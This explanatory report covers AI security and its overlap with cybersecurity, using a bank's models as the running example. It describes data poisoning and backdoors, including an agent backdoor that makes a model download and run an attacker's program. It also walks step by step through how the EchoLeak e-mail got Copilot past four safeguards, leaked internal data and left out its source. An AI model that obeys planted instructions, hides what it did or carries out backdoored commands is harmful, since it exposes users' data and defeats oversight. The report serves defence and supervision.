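# Where AI security and cybersecurity overlap, and who should supervise it

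## What information security and AI security each protect

Information security, or cybersecurity, protects data and computer systems against loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. AI security protects AI models, their data and the systems built on them against deliberate interference, theft and misuse. The two fields overlap because an AI system is software running on ordinary computers, and an intruder who gets into the computer can usually get at the model too. They diverge because developers train the central part of a modern AI system on data instead of writing it by hand.

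Many governments already had a cybersecurity agency when they began to ask who should supervise AI. Whether that agency should do it depends partly on how much of the work it already knows how to do.

In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* (2023), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argued that AI is software and should be secured like other software. Programs that open model files should therefore resist malicious code, flaws in AI products should get public identifiers as other software flaws do, and a product's inventory of components should list its models and their data. This is still good advice, but it does more to secure the software around a model than the model's behaviour.

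### Three properties and one bank

*Title 44* of the U.S. Code, which governs the security of federal agencies' information, defines the three properties. Confidentiality means keeping to the authorised limits on who may see information, and it covers personal privacy and trade secrets. Integrity means guarding information against improper change or destruction. Availability means that people can access and use information reliably and on time.

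A bank might use a model to score loan applications. To build it, the bank starts with records of what past borrowers earned and owed, and whether they repaid. In training, an algorithm uses those records to adjust a set of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers fit the known outcomes reasonably well. The bank then deploys the model by connecting it to its live application system. When a new application arrives, the bank runs the model on it to get a score, a step called inference.

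Confidentiality here covers the customers' secrets (their loan records, including any past defaults) and the bank's own, chiefly the model's weights. Both competitors and fraudsters would want the weights.

A bank whose scoring service is down cannot lend, but availability involves more than keeping the service running. Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, point out that attackers of AI systems may try to slow a system, flood it with false positives or wear down its accuracy, and that traditional security assessments often overlook these aims. For example, a monitoring screen would show no fault in a scoring server that answers every request promptly with a useless number.

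The older definition of integrity is harder to apply when the attack comes through the loan application form. Editing the loan database or replacing the file of model weights is an improper change in the statute's sense. But if an applicant adjusts a few figures on the form until the score crosses the bank's threshold, the model gives the wrong answer even though none of the bank's records have been altered.

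Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, measured how much damage this could do. They used nearly 400,000 loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform, and let simulated applicants alter only what a real one might plausibly manipulate: income, debt-to-income ratio, the balance and usage of revolving credit, the loan's stated purpose and the postcode. In the worst case, the share of bad loans that one model caught fell from 76% to 51%. By the paper's counts, the model passed roughly 3,100 more bad loans as good in a test round of about 62,600 loans. A different type of model fell only from 77% to 75% under the same attack.

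The paper calls the overall loss moderate. That is fair on its main measure, how well a model ranks good loans above bad ones, but the paper also advises lenders to watch missed defaults first. The simulation favored the attacker by assuming, in the worst attack, full knowledge of the model's internals. It probably also favored the attacker by not requiring applicants to show payslips.

### How the attack classes map onto the three properties

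The nearest thing to a common vocabulary for such attacks is the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-driven nature of these systems, and sorts them by the attacker's goal, the stage at which the attack happens (training or deployment), and what the attacker controls and knows. In a "white-box" attack the attacker has full knowledge of the system, while in a "black-box" attack they can only send inputs and read the outputs.

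Three of the goals are the familiar properties under slightly different names. Researchers in this field tend to write "privacy" where security people write "confidentiality", and they use it both for leaks about the people in the training data and for leaks of the model itself. The meaning of integrity changes more. For Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker violates integrity by forcing a system to perform badly against its intended objectives. The applicant who manipulates the form therefore violates integrity, which covers what the model does as well as what the bank has stored.

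| Attack class | What the attacker needs | Property at stake | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, during training | Control of some training data, the weights or the training code | Integrity; availability if the damage ruins the model for everyone | Someone plants false loan histories so that certain applicants score well |
| Evasion, after deployment | Control of the input | Integrity | An applicant adjusts the figures on the form |
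| Privacy attacks, after deployment | Often only the ability to send queries | Confidentiality | Someone works out who was in the loan records, or copies the model |
| Energy-latency attacks, after deployment | The ability to send queries | Availability | Someone sends inputs that use up computing time and slow the service |
| Misuse (generative AI only) | Often only the ability to send queries | None of the three, cleanly | Someone talks the bank's chatbot into output that the bank has tried to block |

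In practice, one attack can lead to another. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made close copies of models that classify tabular data, such as the data from a loan form, by sending queries and recording the answers. The attack requires the service to return probabilities, and the attacker must already have some similar data and know what type of model the service uses. The researchers measured how often the copies agreed with the originals but did not use the copies to attack anything. Vassilev and colleagues note, though, that copying a model is often a step towards other attacks. A fraudster with a good copy could test versions of a loan application on it until one passed. A breach of confidentiality would then have led to a breach of integrity, and the all-seeing applicant in the lending experiment would seem more realistic.

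Misuse is harder to classify. A user who gets a chatbot past its owner's restrictions may not leak any records or interrupt any service. This could count as an integrity violation, since the output departs from what the owner intended, but NIST treats misuse as a separate attacker goal. That seems right, because the person harmed is often outside the system. A scoring model that returns a single number offers little scope for this kind of misuse.

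The taxonomy leaves attacks on the underlying computer platforms to traditional cybersecurity. It also excludes failures that happen without an adversary, such as inaccuracy.

### Why the overlap is only partial

In conventional software, an engineer who understands a flaw can usually find the lines responsible and rewrite them. Much of an AI system's behaviour is learned, so engineers can't patch it this way. A neural network that scores loans, for example, has no line of code that approves a doctored application. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights for hidden vulnerabilities as they often can with open-source code.

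The usual remedy is to retrain the model with examples of the attack mixed in, but this also affects how it handles unaltered applications. When Niewzwaag and colleagues retrained their worst-hit model on one kind of doctored application, it caught 94% of the defaults doctored in that way. They think this was partly because it had learned to recognise the fixed size of the alteration. On unaltered applications, however, it caught only 68% of defaults, down from 76%. Its overall accuracy rose slightly because it wrongly flagged fewer good borrowers. A security engineer can't decide whether the bank should want this model, because that depends on how much a bad loan costs the bank compared with a lost customer.

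In SQL injection, an old attack on databases, software treats a user's text as a command. Programmers can prevent this by keeping text and commands apart, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that a language model has no inherent separation between data and instructions. In prompt injection, a model follows instructions in text it was meant to read only as data. This attack may therefore "never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, according to the agency, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. Vassilev has since offered a mathematical proof that some prompt can always get past an AI system's defences. According to Quality Digest, the proof doesn't show attackers how to find that prompt, so strengthening the defences still makes attacks more difficult.

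This difference does not apply to every part of an AI system. Engineers can patch the login page, the database and the program that loads the weights, which are the parts a cybersecurity agency knows best.

An AI system can also do harm when nobody attacks it. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety, which concerns unintended harm, from security, which concerns deliberate attack. They compare the distinction to sending a message. A checksum, a short number computed from the text, shows whether noise on the line has garbled the message. But a forger can alter the text and compute a new checksum, and preventing that requires a secret key. They also give the example of a medical AI that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of built-in bias.

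Suppose the bank's loan officers turned down people from certain districts for decades, and the model learned to do the same from their records. The weights are the ones the bank meant to deploy, no data has leaked and the service is up, so integrity, confidentiality and availability all hold. The model still turns down people who could repay.

This probably would not count as a security incident. The U.S. Code defines an incident as an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information without lawful authority, or one that violates the law or security policy. Few people would apply the second half to an unlawful scoring rule, since the statute is about securing federal information systems, though its literal wording might cover one.

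*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) distinguishes safety from security by scope and by when the work is finished, rather than by intent. Safety belongs to the whole system, including the people in it and their foreseeable misuse, and the work can stop for a time once the risk is at a level society tolerates. Security applies at boundaries that the owner of a policy draws, and the work has no such stopping point against an adversary who adapts. On this view, much of what AI developers and lawmakers call safety is security. This reading is contentious, but it is a reason to look at what an authority does before relying on its name.

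It is also hard for the bank to tell whether an error is deliberate. Niewzwaag and colleagues tested random corruption of the form's fields alongside the deliberate attacks, and it hurt the models' ranking of loans about as much. But most of the deliberate attacks lowered the number of applications flagged as likely defaults, while random corruption raised it. A bank that watches thousands of applications might notice such a shift, but it could not tell from a single bad loan whether the form contained a lie or a typing error.

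### Who might supervise, and how to compare them

Five kinds of public body could plausibly claim authority to supervise the bank's model. A cybersecurity agency, such as CISA or the NCSC, knows how intruders get into systems and what they take. It would ask who can access the model's weights and the loan records, but it would not normally judge who should get a loan.

An AI authority applies law written for AI. Spain's AI authority, AESIA, has a non-binding guide to the cybersecurity of high-risk systems (the category in which the EU's AI Act places credit scoring), which shows how close the two jobs can be. AESIA (2025) covers poisoning, evasion and the extraction of data or models, and refers firms to ISO/IEC 27001, a general standard for managing information security. It leaves out general cyber threats but reminds firms that these still apply. The starting point is different, though,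 because AESIA wants firms to begin with the risks to people's rights and work from there to the technical vulnerabilities.

The sector regulator, here a banking supervisor, is concerned with whether the bank's loans get repaid, so 3,100 missed defaults are a problem even if no fraudster was involved. A data protection authority enforces the rules on personal data, which in the EU include provisions on automated decisions. A consumer protection authority checks whether the lender treats its customers fairly and honestly. Countries divide these last tasks differently, and one body may hold several of them.

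Customers and those who protect them want to know why a bank refused a loan, while a security specialist may worry that explanations help people copy the model. Magara and colleagues found that, for the simple models they tested, a ranking of the most influential factors did not consistently help someone copy the model. Withholding the cut-off values that one common explanation tool returns did not stop the copying. They do not extend the result to other explanation methods. Still, refusing to explain loan decisions looks like a weak security measure.

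Four questions bring out how a country has divided the work.

1. Who can inspect? Documents reveal only so much about a model whose behaviour sits in its weights. An inspector has to run the model, and preferably attack it, which takes a legal right of access and staff who know how.

2. Whom must the company tell first? The bank may have to report before it knows whether anyone attacked it. If the duty to report depends on there having been an attacker, the bank can wait, or guess.

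3. Who can order a change? An order to retrain has side effects, as the lending experiment showed. A cybersecurity agency might be satisfied with the hardened model while the banking supervisor objects that it misses more ordinary defaults.

4. Who answers for failures without an attacker? That is, which authority has to act when the model goes on refusing people from the wrong districts and nobody has broken into anything? A cybersecurity agency may have no case to open. The data protection or consumer authority may have the case and nobody on its staff who can test the model.

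## Poisoned training data and tampered model files

Suppose the bank also wants a chatbot for its customers. Few banks would train a language model from scratch, so this one downloads a model that another organisation trained, adjusts it on its own documents and connects it to its website. An attacker could have tampered with the model's files or its training text before the bank downloaded it. Security teams have dealt with tampered files for decades, but tampered training text is a newer problem, and an inspector who checks only the files could pass a model trained on altered text.

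### The 250-document experiment

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. Anyone can publish there, so anyone can attempt data poisoning, which means planting material in training data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants. The aim is often a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

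Earlier studies of pretraining poisoning generally assumed that the attacker controlled some percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model read about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

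Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a genuine document, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model with a working backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

To measure this, the researchers had the models continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable each token is given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means, roughly, that each token was as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely candidates. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because at that point the text was noticeably degraded.

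The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Results varied more between model sizes with 250 documents than with 500. In the chart Anthropic published with its summary, the final rise was about 240 for the smallest model and mostly between 400 and 500 for the larger ones, so if anything the attack affected the larger models more.

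The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The poison's share is that number divided by the total tokens in each model's training text. The last column shows how many such documents an attacker would have needed under the old assumption that poison must make up 0.1% of the training text.

| Model size (weights) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
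|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

If attackers need a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed percentage of the training data, a larger training set gives no protection and offers more places to plant them. A filter would then have to limit how many poisoned documents get through, not just what percentage. One that removes 99% of them would defeat an attacker who planted 250, but not one who planted 50,000 in the hope that 500 would get through.

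Anthropic plays down the benefit to attackers, arguing that their main difficulty was always getting any chosen text into a developer's training set. It adds that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could just make the page longer. This is reasonable as a point about the attacker's work, but it doesn't help a defender who has to find the page.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adjust a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They trained one of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed. Whether this worked depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The bank does its own fine-tuning, and a contractor who supplies example conversations for the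 chatbot would be well placed to interfere.

### What the gibberish test leaves open

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining. It is easy to teach but not very useful to an attacker, except perhaps to make a chatbot fail on certain pages. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether 250 documents could teach a model to leak customer records. The largest model tested was also much smaller than today's leading ones, and the researchers did not put these models through the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate test, they taught another model to switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

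In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied whether an attacker could get text into a training set by posting it in the comments on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. In a simulation, about 72% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters that developers use to remove junk. Multiplying the three rates gives an attacker about a 0.13% chance of success per page.

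At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training set, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. This estimate probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The comments in the simulation averaged under 40 words, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments have the same effect as 250 long documents. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison but left about two-thirds of the planted claims intact when they read like ordinary opinions.

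The other study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), deals with the more alarming possibility. An agent is a model that acts on a computer, for example by running commands, and the researchers tried to make one download and run an attacker's program. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison, and then turned each model into an agent using only clean data. Their most effective poison looked like ordinary technical writing. An example would be a note about a routine repair that includes the command to use for files in a certain location. The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request without further action by the attacker.

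The largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the triggering requests. It never did so on a standard set of ordinary requests, and its scores on general ability tests matched those of an unpoisoned model, so an evaluator who tested only for competence would have had no reason to suspect it. When the poison consisted of sample conversations showing the attack, that rate was only 3.2%, so the more effective poison was also harder to detect with a filter.

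This shows that a dangerous backdoor can survive clean fine-tuning, but not that a few hundred documents are enough to plant one. Based on the paper's ratios, 0.1% of the text was about half a million documents. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a different, much weaker kind of trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. Every model read the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training text.

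The two studies also found opposite effects of model size. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the attack grew stronger in larger models, from 13.1% to 92.7%. Graf and colleagues trained their models to favour one company over a rival, and the larger models kept less of that bias after fine-tuning. About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and under 15% in one with 709 million weights. The results may differ because a general preference shows up in ordinary answers, where fine-tuning can weaken it, whereas clean examples seldom affect a behaviour tied to a trigger. Neither study tested this explanation, and both used small models.

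### Model files that run code

Tampering with model files is the older attack, and it doesn't require the model to learn anything. Many developers save models with pickle, a Python format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can include calls to other programs. Anyone who loads a model from a malicious file therefore runs the attacker's code on their own computer, with their own access rights, before they use the model.

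Malicious model files have appeared repeatedly on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) describes many malicious repositories there that exploited pickle files. *ShadowPickle* (2026) cites press reports of more than 100 malicious models in 2024, and of others in 2025 that escaped detection by using broken pickle files. Hugging Face scans uploads against lists of permitted and forbidden instructions, but such lists are never complete, and both papers describe ways to evade this kind of scanner.

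Even so, tampered model files are much easier to defend against than poisoned text. Defenders can open an unknown file on an isolated machine and watch what it does. They can also avoid the problem by requiring a format such as safetensors, which stores the weights as plain numbers and contains no code to execute. CISA's advice that programs should open model files safely covers this case well.

Microsoft distinguishes the two attacks by where the tampering is. Malicious code in a model file is ordinary malware, and malware scanners are the first line of defence. A poisoned model contains no malicious code. Its weights are numbers like any other model's, and a safetensors file will deliver them to the bank unchanged. The two attacks can also be combined. *PickleBall* (2025), a paper on loading pickle files safely, cites a report of an exploit called Sleepy Pickle, in which a malicious file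 poisons the model.

### What a signature proves

The bank also needs to know that the file it downloaded is the one the developer released. Software companies have long used digital signatures for this, and in 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, adopted a common format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works. In outline:

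1. The developer runs every file that belongs to the model through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight gives a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.

2. The developer puts the hashes into one list, called a manifest, and signs the list with a private key that only the developer holds. The manifest can cover the weights, the settings, the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens) and the training datasets.

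3. The signature goes into a separate file, so that the model itself stays as it was.

4. The bank recomputes the hashes from its own copy and compares them with the list. It then uses the developer's public key to check that the developer signed that list.

A hash alone would have the same weakness as the checksum on a forged message, which is why the developer needs the private key. Keys are a nuisance to look after, so the format also allows "keyless" signing through a service called Sigstore. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that Sigstore uses a certificate to tie the signature to the signer's identity, and that the person verifying also checks for a record of the signature in a public log.

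An attacker can sign a tampered model with their own key, and the signature will still pass the mathematical check. The person checking therefore has to state whose signature they expect, a detail that is easy to skip. IBM tells users of its Granite models to do this by naming the company's signing identity in the command. IBM still describes the feature as experimental.

If all of this succeeds, the bank knows that the holder of a particular key or identity signed these files and that nobody has changed them since, but it doesn't know what happened before the signing. Suppose poisoned pages entered the developer's training text in January and planted a backdoor in the model, which the developer signed in June. The signature covers the backdoor because it is in the weights the developer hashed, so the model will pass verification for every customer. A stricter signing procedure would not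 help, because the developer is honest and has signed exactly the model it meant to release.

Maruseac and colleagues say successful verification confirms a model as "untampered and authentic". This is true of the files after signing, but a buyer could easily assume that it also rules out earlier tampering or poisoning. Signing the datasets as well has the same limit, since a signature can reveal later changes but not poison that was already in the data.

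The signature also stops matching once the bank fine-tunes the model, because fine-tuning changes the weights. The bank then has to sign its own version, and it would need to check its deployment records to know whether the live chatbot still runs that version.

### Lists of ingredients

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a list of the components in a piece of software. When a flaw is found in a widely used component, an organisation can use the list to check whether it has that component and where. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set out what such a list should contain for an AI system. For each model, the list should give the name, version, producer, hash, training methods and any earlier model it was derived from. For each dataset, it should give a hash, the origin and how the data was collected, cleaned and labelled.

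The list is voluntary, and people compiling it can enter "unknown" for the hash of a model file they can't access. Web crawling is one of the suggested entries for a dataset's origin. That would be true of most of the text used to train a large language model, but the bank couldn't tell from it whether 250 of the pages were poisoned. The working group says the list is not sufficient on its own and has to be used with tools such as vulnerability scanners.

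Such a list is more useful after researchers find poison in a public dataset. A bank with a good list can find out in minutes whether its chatbot derives from a model trained on that dataset. Without one, it would have to ask its supplier, which might have to ask its own supplier. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from France's national cybersecurity agency, presents faster response as one of the main benefits. For this to work, developers must know what went into their models and be willing to disclose it, but many treat their training data as a trade secret.

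CISA, the NCSC and their German, Italian, French, Canadian and Japanese counterparts were among the cybersecurity agencies that wrote this document. They considered adding a separate entry for how much a system decides on its own, since this affects how much damage a compromised system could do. They left it out, noting that some countries may deal with it through safety requirements. The agencies are also applying their general rules to AI. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, issued in July 2026 with agencies from several other countries, replaces a list from 2021. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* confirms that the new list also applies to AI software.

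### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

Neither signatures nor lists can show whether a model's weights contain a backdoor. The longest public effort to find backdoors in weights was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis involves checking the weights for statistical anomalies without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the analyst has others to compare them with, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion involves working backwards from the bad behaviour to find an input that causes it. It did better on larger models but takes far more computing power.

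Reese and colleagues call the older detection methods obsolete for language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger could be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. They also consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender who has weakened a backdoor can't be sure that none of it is left.

Later work is somewhat more encouraging. Microsoft's scanner, released in 2026, exploits the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. When given only the markers that normally open a conversation, such a model often reproduces fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and ranks suspicious phrases by their effect on the model's internal workings and output. It needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor, and Microsoft reports a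 low false-alarm rate on models of up to 14 billion weights.

Microsoft's scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code, a little differently each time, is harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's underlying idea, though not the full scanner, on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. This suggests that a trigger made of a theme or a tone may seldom show up in such texts.

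Microsoft also found that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often set off the backdoor, so a scanner does not need to find the exact phrase. But in fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, models mostly behaved normally when given a similar but incorrect trigger. If an attacker can make a backdoor that precise, a scanner can no longer rely on inexact matches.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, analysed model weights without running the models and correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The two types of model tested were small, with a few hundred million weights each. When training also penalised the traces that the test looks for, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in each of the eight resulting models, but no longer ranked first overall. Khilar explains this failure but offers no fix.

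Finding a trigger is also a different task from disabling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German on a trigger. It found internal features that distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but some of these features had no control over what the model did next. Suppressing certain other features did stop the switch. However, the paper studied triggers that were known in advance, and the bank's engineers would not know which trigger to look for.

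### What a cybersecurity inspector could check

An inspector from a cybersecurity agency could do much of this work at the bank with skills the agency already has. Checking a signature takes one command, though the inspector has to specify the correct signer. The inspector could also reject pickle files or open them in isolation, compare the bill of materials with what is on the server, and find out who was able to edit the examples used to fine-tune the bank's chatbot. This last check is ordinary access control, and it may be the most valuable because fine-tuning data is the part of the training that the bank can effectively protect.

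The inspector could also limit the damage from a backdoor that nobody has found. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in isolation with as few permissions as possible, and requiring a person to approve risky commands. A security engineer would give the same advice about any untrusted program. These precautions work whatever triggers the backdoor, but they protect less against a chatbot that tells customers something false, because there is no command to block.

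A security team can also run a backdoor scanner and test any candidate trigger it produces by typing it into the model. If the scanner finds nothing, a machine learning specialist has to judge whether this type of scanner could have detected a backdoor triggered by a theme, or one whose maker knew how the scanner works. It also takes a specialist to judge whether a developer's data filters would catch poison written as ordinary prose, or whether a repaired model is clean and still works properly. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems include measures against data poisoning, so an authority that enforces them will need such specialists on staff or on call.

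The authority will also need access to the model files. Microsoft's scanner works only on those files, so if the bank rents its chatbot's model over the internet, neither the bank nor its inspector can scan it. The authority would have to inspect the model at the developer, quite possibly in another country, using whatever powers it has there.

Even a confirmed trigger does not prove an attack. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop weaknesses of this kind on their own when they learn false shortcuts from their data, such as linking cows with grass. They call these weaknesses natural trojans, and an attacker can exploit them much like planted ones. An inspector who finds that an odd phrase makes the chatbot misbehave may be unable to tell whether somebody planted the weakness.

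## EchoLeak and attacks on models in use

An attacker who can't reach a model's weights or training data may still control something the model reads while it is in use. EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025, is a well-documented example. Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's e-mail, files and chats. An outsider could have made Copilot leak that material by sending an employee one e-mail, which the employee would not have had to open.

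### How EchoLeak got past four safeguards

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, it searches the mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt along with the question. The mailbox also contains mail from strangers, so their text can end up in the same prompt as confidential files. EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection because the instructions reached the model inside a document rather than from the user.

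The finders' own account is by Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The team, Aim Labs, wrote a long e-mail covering many everyday office topics, so that Copilot's search would pick it up for a wide range of questions. The e-mail contained instructions to take the most sensitive information in the prompt and add it to a web address on the attacker's server. Four safeguards should have prevented this:

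1. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. The researchers worded their instructions as if for the employee and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let them through.

2. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, because a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. The filter caught the usual way of writing a link but missed an alternative notation. The same gap let images through, and a browser loads an image without waiting for a click.

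3. The browser would load images on Copilot's page only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request, so the data could leave through Microsoft's own server.

4. Copilot normally names the sources of its answers. The e-mail included a request not to mention it, and Copilot left it out.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public accounts, reports that Microsoft finished the fix on its own servers in May 2025 and publicly disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything.

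Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record. The scores differ mainly because only Microsoft assumed that the damage crossed from one protected part of the system into another. Microsoft's assumption better fits the account of the people who found the flaw. They saw the central failure as letting a stranger's e-mail draw on internal files.

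Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real victim. Three days after publication, CISA had recorded no exploitation, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers. A customer could hardly have checked this alone, because Microsoft runs the service and the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

The gap in the link filter and the overly broad list of approved sites are ordinary web flaws that engineers can fix by changing code. Reddy and Gujral match every stage of the attack to controls in NIST's general security catalogue, such as least privilege and boundary protection. A cybersecurity inspector would therefore recognize the control that each failure falls under. The classifier's failure falls under input validation, but inspectors have no test for a politely worded paragraph comparable to those for a date or an account number.

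Closing these gaps blocked one route for taking data out, but it did not stop the model from following a stranger's instructions. Researchers had already found a similar flaw in Copilot in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), an attack using that flaw also began with an e-mail but needed the user to click a link. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, counted a dozen products with the same pattern.

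### Why the fix for databases does not work here

In SQL injection, a user's text becomes part of a command in the database language SQL. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. When a bank clerk searches for a customer by name, the program sends the database a command with a blank for the name and sends the name separately. The database treats whatever fills the blank as a name to look up, even if it is written in SQL.

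A language model has no equivalent of the blank. The NCSC's David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Copilot's standing instructions, the employee's question and the stranger's e-mail all reach it as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark the e-mail as data and train the model to give it less weight. This makes attacks harder, but it doesn't guarantee the separation between instructions and data that a database enforces.

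David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", an old term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix such a program. David C, however, calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the harm with safeguards that don't depend on a model. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

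One such safeguard, which David C takes from an online exchange between Willison and another programmer, is to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. After reading a stranger's e-mail, Copilot would lose access to internal files for that answer. This would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also stop Copilot from answering the sort of question people buy it for, such as whether a supplier's latest offer matches the contract on file.

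The history of SQL injection is a reason not to wait for a complete fix. Security researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but David C says it peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them. He expects a similar wave of breaches if companies now add language models to their products in the same way.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

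Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of data theft. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) sets a broader rule that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger any harmful action. According to the paper, general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so its designs restrict each agent to a narrower job.

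CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies this idea with two models. Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise the job applications in a database and send the summary to Julie. A privileged model receives only the manager's request and writes a short program that fetches the applications, has them summarised and sends the result to Julie. Ordinary software then runs the program. For the summary, it passes the applications to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return text. An instruction hidden in an application may spoil the summary, but it can't add a step that e-mails the data to someone else.

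The software also tracks where each piece of data came from and can check a rule before every action, for example that applicants' details may go only to staff entitled to see them. Such rules matter because separating the plan from the data would probably not have stopped EchoLeak by itself. The attack needed no extra step, only an answer containing an image, and a quarantined model that read both the e-mail and the files could have written that answer.

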